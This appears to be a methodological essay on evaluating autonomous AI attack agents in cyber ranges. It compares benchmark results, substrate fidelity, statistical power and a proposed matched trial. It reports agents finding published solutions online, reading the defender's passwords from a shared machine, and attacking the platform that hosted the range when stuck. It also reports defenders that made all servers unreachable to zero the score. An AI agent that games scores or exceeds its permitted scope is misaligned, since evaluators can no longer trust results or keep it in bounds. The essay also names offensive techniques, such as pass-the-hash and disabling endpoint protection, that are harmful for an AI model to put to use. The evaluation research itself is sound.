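A technique missing from the range affects the score only if the agent could have used it. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested six AI systems on seven kinds of attack. All six scored zero on man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker intercepts traffic between two machines, so removing those attacks from the range would not have reduced the number of successes for any system.

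But the zero partly reflects how the target machines were configured. Some agents tried ARP spoofing on machines with static ARP tables, which ignore false replies, or forged DNS answers for a client that used encrypted DNS. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents' inability to react in real time, but a faster agent would also have failed against a static table. The agents also used models that are now old, so the zero is weak evidence about current agents.

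### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to have run the same scenario with the same AI agent on two substrates. Nakata and Otsuka compared containers with virtual machines, but they used scanners and exploit modules instead of an agent. Jiang and colleagues varied the network's size and kept the attack path, agent and budget the same, but every network consisted of containers.

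Some researchers have moved agents between simulated and emulated networks. These agents learn by trial and error and choose from a fixed list of actions. *NASimEmu* (2023) describes an agent that was trained in a simulation and then reached a sensitive host in an emulated network within 17 steps. Unreliable connections caused a few actions to fail, but the agent recovered by repeating them. This was a single demonstration, and an agent with a fixed list of actions has fewer ways to run into a fidelity gap than a language model that writes its own commands. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) reports moving similar agents between simulators but still lists direct emulation as an open challenge.

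The closest matched experiment tests defenders rather than attackers. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) describes one ransomware attack as 11 events, five of them malicious, and converts all 11 into three log formats. Two simple defensive programs both detected all five malicious events in every format. In the third format, which records a process and its network connection in separate rows, one program identified the responsible process for only three of the five. The other joined the rows and identified the process for all five.

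The attack and the programs stayed the same, so the log format must have caused the difference. The detection rate alone would not have shown this difference. The experiment used prepared records instead of live machines, but an attacker's success rate could also fail to show a substrate's effect.

### What the existing ranges show

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report attacker success of 41% to 100% across three platforms without AI defenders. Hack The Box, a training company, provides the practice networks P.O.O. and Dante. MHBench is an open-source set of networks, and CYBER RANGES is a commercial provider of military and company exercises. The table also includes *Autonomous Adversary*, in which agents attacked a live Windows domain with endpoint protection. The table gives the best result in each test, which for *Autonomous Adversary* comes from the fully autonomous mode, where the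 agent wrote its own plan and knew nothing about the network except its starting point.

| Test | Model | Time limit | What counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P.O.O., 2 machines | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 8 hours | Flags | 5 of 5 |
| Dante, 15 machines | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 8 hours | Flags | 14 of 27 |
| MHBench, 8 networks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 hour each | Flags | 67 of 164 |
| CYBER RANGES, company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Hosts fully compromised | 11 of 13 |
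| CYBER RANGES, military exercise | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Hosts fully compromised | All 15 planned hosts or more |
| *Autonomous Adversary*, first scenario | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None given | Tasks the agent set itself | 16 of 20 |
| *Autonomous Adversary*, second scenario | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None given | Tasks the agent set itself | 10 of 20 |

The 41% is the MHBench result, and the 100% refers to solving P.O.O. and taking over the domains in the CYBER RANGES exercises. These figures don't show that MHBench is the hardest platform, because its attacker had an hour per network, while the military exercise took about 48 hours over several sessions. In the first session, which lasted more than four hours, the attacker took only 3 of 15 hosts, so a one-hour limit on that exercise could easily have reversed the order.

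The spread also isn't evidence about containers, because MHBench runs virtual machines on OpenStack and the Windows hosts on the other platforms can't be containers either. The platforms differ in their networks, vulnerabilities, time limits and scoring, and any of these could explain the results.

*Autonomous Adversary* shows how much an agent's starting information can matter. In its first scenario, the agent starts on a Windows workstation and must read a protected file on another machine. To do so, it has to switch off endpoint protection and log in with an administrator's stolen password hash (pass-the-hash). With a human-written plan of nine tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all nine. When it wrote its own plan, it completed 19 of 20 tasks and read the file. In the fully autonomous mode, it completed only 5 of 20. The tasks differed, so these fractions are not strictly comparable, but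 the contrast is large even though the network was the same each time.

The same model completely solved P.O.O., which is also a Windows domain. The difference between that result and the 5 of 20 in *Autonomous Adversary* may not be due to the latter's endpoint protection. The agents also used different software to run their commands and had different token budgets, and one test counted flags while the other counted tasks. Both studies report the best of several runs, which depends partly on the number of runs.

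The logs are more informative than the scores. In *Autonomous Adversary*, one agent needed four attempts to create a folder and switch off endpoint protection. Its remote commands failed on Windows first because of their syntax, then because it lacked permission. An agent wouldn't meet those errors in a range of Linux containers. In the company network at CYBER RANGES, the attacker used default and reused passwords, then posed as a domain controller to request every account's password hash from the real one. It exploited no software vulnerabilities. Sharing a kernel between the Linux hosts would probably have changed little, but that last step would have been impossible without the Windows domain.

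### Errors in both directions

A missing route or unreliable equipment makes an agent look weaker, but a cheap range doesn't always do so. Eight of Claude Opus 4.5's ten runs on Dante ended with at most one flag because network connections were lost or tools stopped responding. In *Autonomous Adversary*, errors at the company serving one model affected that model's attempts. An average that included such runs would reflect equipment failures as well as the agent's ability.

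Shortcuts make an agent look more capable than it is. One team of agents appeared to capture 19 flags on Dante, but it had found published solutions online, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could verify only 14. In another trial, the attacker and defender shared a management machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords for the whole network. Moving the two agents to separate machines fixed this. When attackers could make no progress, they also attacked the platform hosting the range until the researchers told them it was out of bounds.

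Leaving out defenders also inflates scores, but it is hard to tell by how much. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that AI defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from the company network, where the number of compromised hosts fell from 11 to 6. But the 11 came from the more successful of two undefended attacks, and the other also ended with 6, partly because some workstations crashed. The defended attack took nearly three times as long as the more successful undefended one, so the defender probably had an effect. With so few runs, though, ordinary variation could explain much of the drop in compromised hosts.

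The range of 0% to 55% also omits results for weaker defences. When a smaller model defended the company network, the attacker again took 11 hosts. On MHBench's 30-host network, the attacker captured 18 to 21 flags against a single defender on one host. It had captured 20 with no defender, according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction describes that baseline as 100%.

The defences that reduced the attacker to zero flags on that network made every server unreachable. The score counted only flags, so defenders weren't penalised for cutting off the company's staff too. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that defenders trained without simulated users may learn to disrupt normal traffic. A real security team usually can't keep staff cut off for long, so the zero probably understates what the attacker could do against a working company.

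In the military exercise, the smaller model put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls. The attacker still took no hosts in just under five hours, mainly because strong passwords and limits on repeated logins were in place from the start. With no defender, the attacker had succeeded only in a session of more than 22 hours, so the shorter trial may explain part of the defence's apparent success.

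### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent in the example range has two ways to take over the domain controller. Using a password from the database works in 30% of runs, and name-resolution poisoning works in 40%. These numbers are invented. If the two routes are independent, the agent fails only when both fail, and its chance of success is

1 − (0.70 × 0.60) = 0.58

On a network that drops broadcasts and multicasts, only the database password can work, and the agent succeeds in 30% of runs. This is roughly half the same agent's success rate on a network that delivers that traffic.

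An evaluator who doesn't know the true rates has to estimate them from repeated runs. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed on each substrate is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.58 − 0.30)² ≈ 45.4

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Rounding up gives about 46 runs per substrate, or 92 in total. If each took 15.4 hours, the median time GPT-6.2 Astra needed for Zero Energy, running them one after another would take 59 days. Running them in parallel would take less time, but the model would cost the same.

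Evaluators usually make far fewer attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports ten attempts per range, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three.

The results of six in ten and three in ten happen to be close to the invented rates of 58% and 30%. With ten runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37 for the difference, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete a range, but ten on each of two substrates would have only about an 11% to 26% chance of detecting the invented drop, depending on the test.

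AISI also records how many of the 32 steps each attempt completes. This gives more information per run than pass or fail, so comparing substrates by steps completed might take fewer runs. The comparison would still have to count only steps that exist on both substrates.

The invented example also assumes that the routes don't affect each other, but they can, because an agent has limited time. Without poisoning, it might spend longer on the database password and succeed more than 30% of the time. Or it might waste hours waiting for name queries that never arrive, and succeed less often.

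A strong agent can score almost the same on both substrates. If the database route worked in 95% of runs, adding poisoning would raise the total only to 97%, and an evaluator would need about 1,500 runs per substrate to detect the difference. The range would still be unable to show whether the agent can poison name queries. This is a serious problem for ranges that the best models solve every time, because perfect scores on two substrates wouldn't show that the substrates are equivalent.

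Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the real company has a security team that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so the agent's true success rate is 29%. A range with neither broadcasts nor a security team would give 30%, which is nearly correct. If the builder then added only the broadcasts, the score would rise to 58% and become less accurate, even though the range had become more realistic.

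### A matched trial

A direct test would keep the scenario, agent and budget the same and change one gap at a time. The full version of the example range could run entirely on virtual machines, with working broadcasts, simulated staff and a defender who responds to alerts. Each other version would remove one feature.

| Version | The only change | Gap tested |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Reference for the others |
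| No name queries | A filter on the virtual switch drops broadcast and multicast name queries | Network segment |
| Shared kernel | The web server and database become containers on one kernel | Kernel |
| No Windows controller | Samba replaces Windows on the domain controller | Operating system |
| No response | The defender ignores every alert | Monitoring |

The filter has to let ARP through so that the hosts can find one another. The containers should have the same addresses, passwords and background services as the virtual machines they replace. In *AutoSUT*, Barbieri and colleagues compute a digital fingerprint of every part of an environment that must stay the same. An evaluator could do this for each version, since an unexpected change in the fingerprint would reveal a difference beyond the intended one.

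Before the trial, the builder should run a scripted attack along every route in every version. If the script can't poison a name query in the full version, the route is broken, and an agent's failure to use it is not evidence about the agent's ability. The script should fail in the version without name queries, which would confirm that the filter works.

The model version must also stay the same throughout the trial. The earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the newer one completed it in six. An update halfway through the trial could therefore have as large an effect as the missing route. Running the versions of the range in random order would reduce the effect of unnoticed changes, such as slower responses from the model's provider. The agent should have no access to published solutions, and the attacker and defender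 need separate machines.

Evaluators should decide in advance which runs to discard. Jiang and colleagues reran those that failed because of the infrastructure but counted refusals and exhausted budgets as failures. A substrate trial could use the same rule, but it should also report the number of discarded runs for each version, because a substrate that crashes often is a poor choice even if it doesn't bias the remaining scores.

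The trial should record which route each successful run used, how long it took, how many commands it needed, and whether it triggered an alert. Suppose the agent succeeds equally often with and without name queries, but uses poisoning in half of its successful runs when the queries are present. Removing the queries then changes how the agent attacks but not how often it succeeds. An evaluator interested only in overall success could accept the cheaper range without name queries, but testing a defence against poisoning requires them.

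Repeating one scenario 46 times also shows only what happens in that scenario. Jiang and colleagues instead had each model attack each range once, covering 287 attack paths, which was enough to show the effect of network size. A substrate trial could likewise run many Linux attack paths once in containers and once in virtual machines, then compare the results path by path. Windows paths would need a different comparison, such as the same virtual machines with and without broadcasts.

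Changing one gap at a time works best when starting from the full version. Name-resolution poisoning needs Windows workstations, a segment that carries the queries and staff who mistype names. Adding any one of these alone to a container range would change nothing, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Removing any one from the full version shows its effect. Some combinations are still worth testing, because an agent that loses one route may switch to another, and the score may fall only when both are gone.

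A trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. With 46 runs per version, it would have a good chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 58% to 30%, but it could easily miss a ten-point drop. Detecting a ten-point difference near a 50% success rate takes nearly 400 runs per version.
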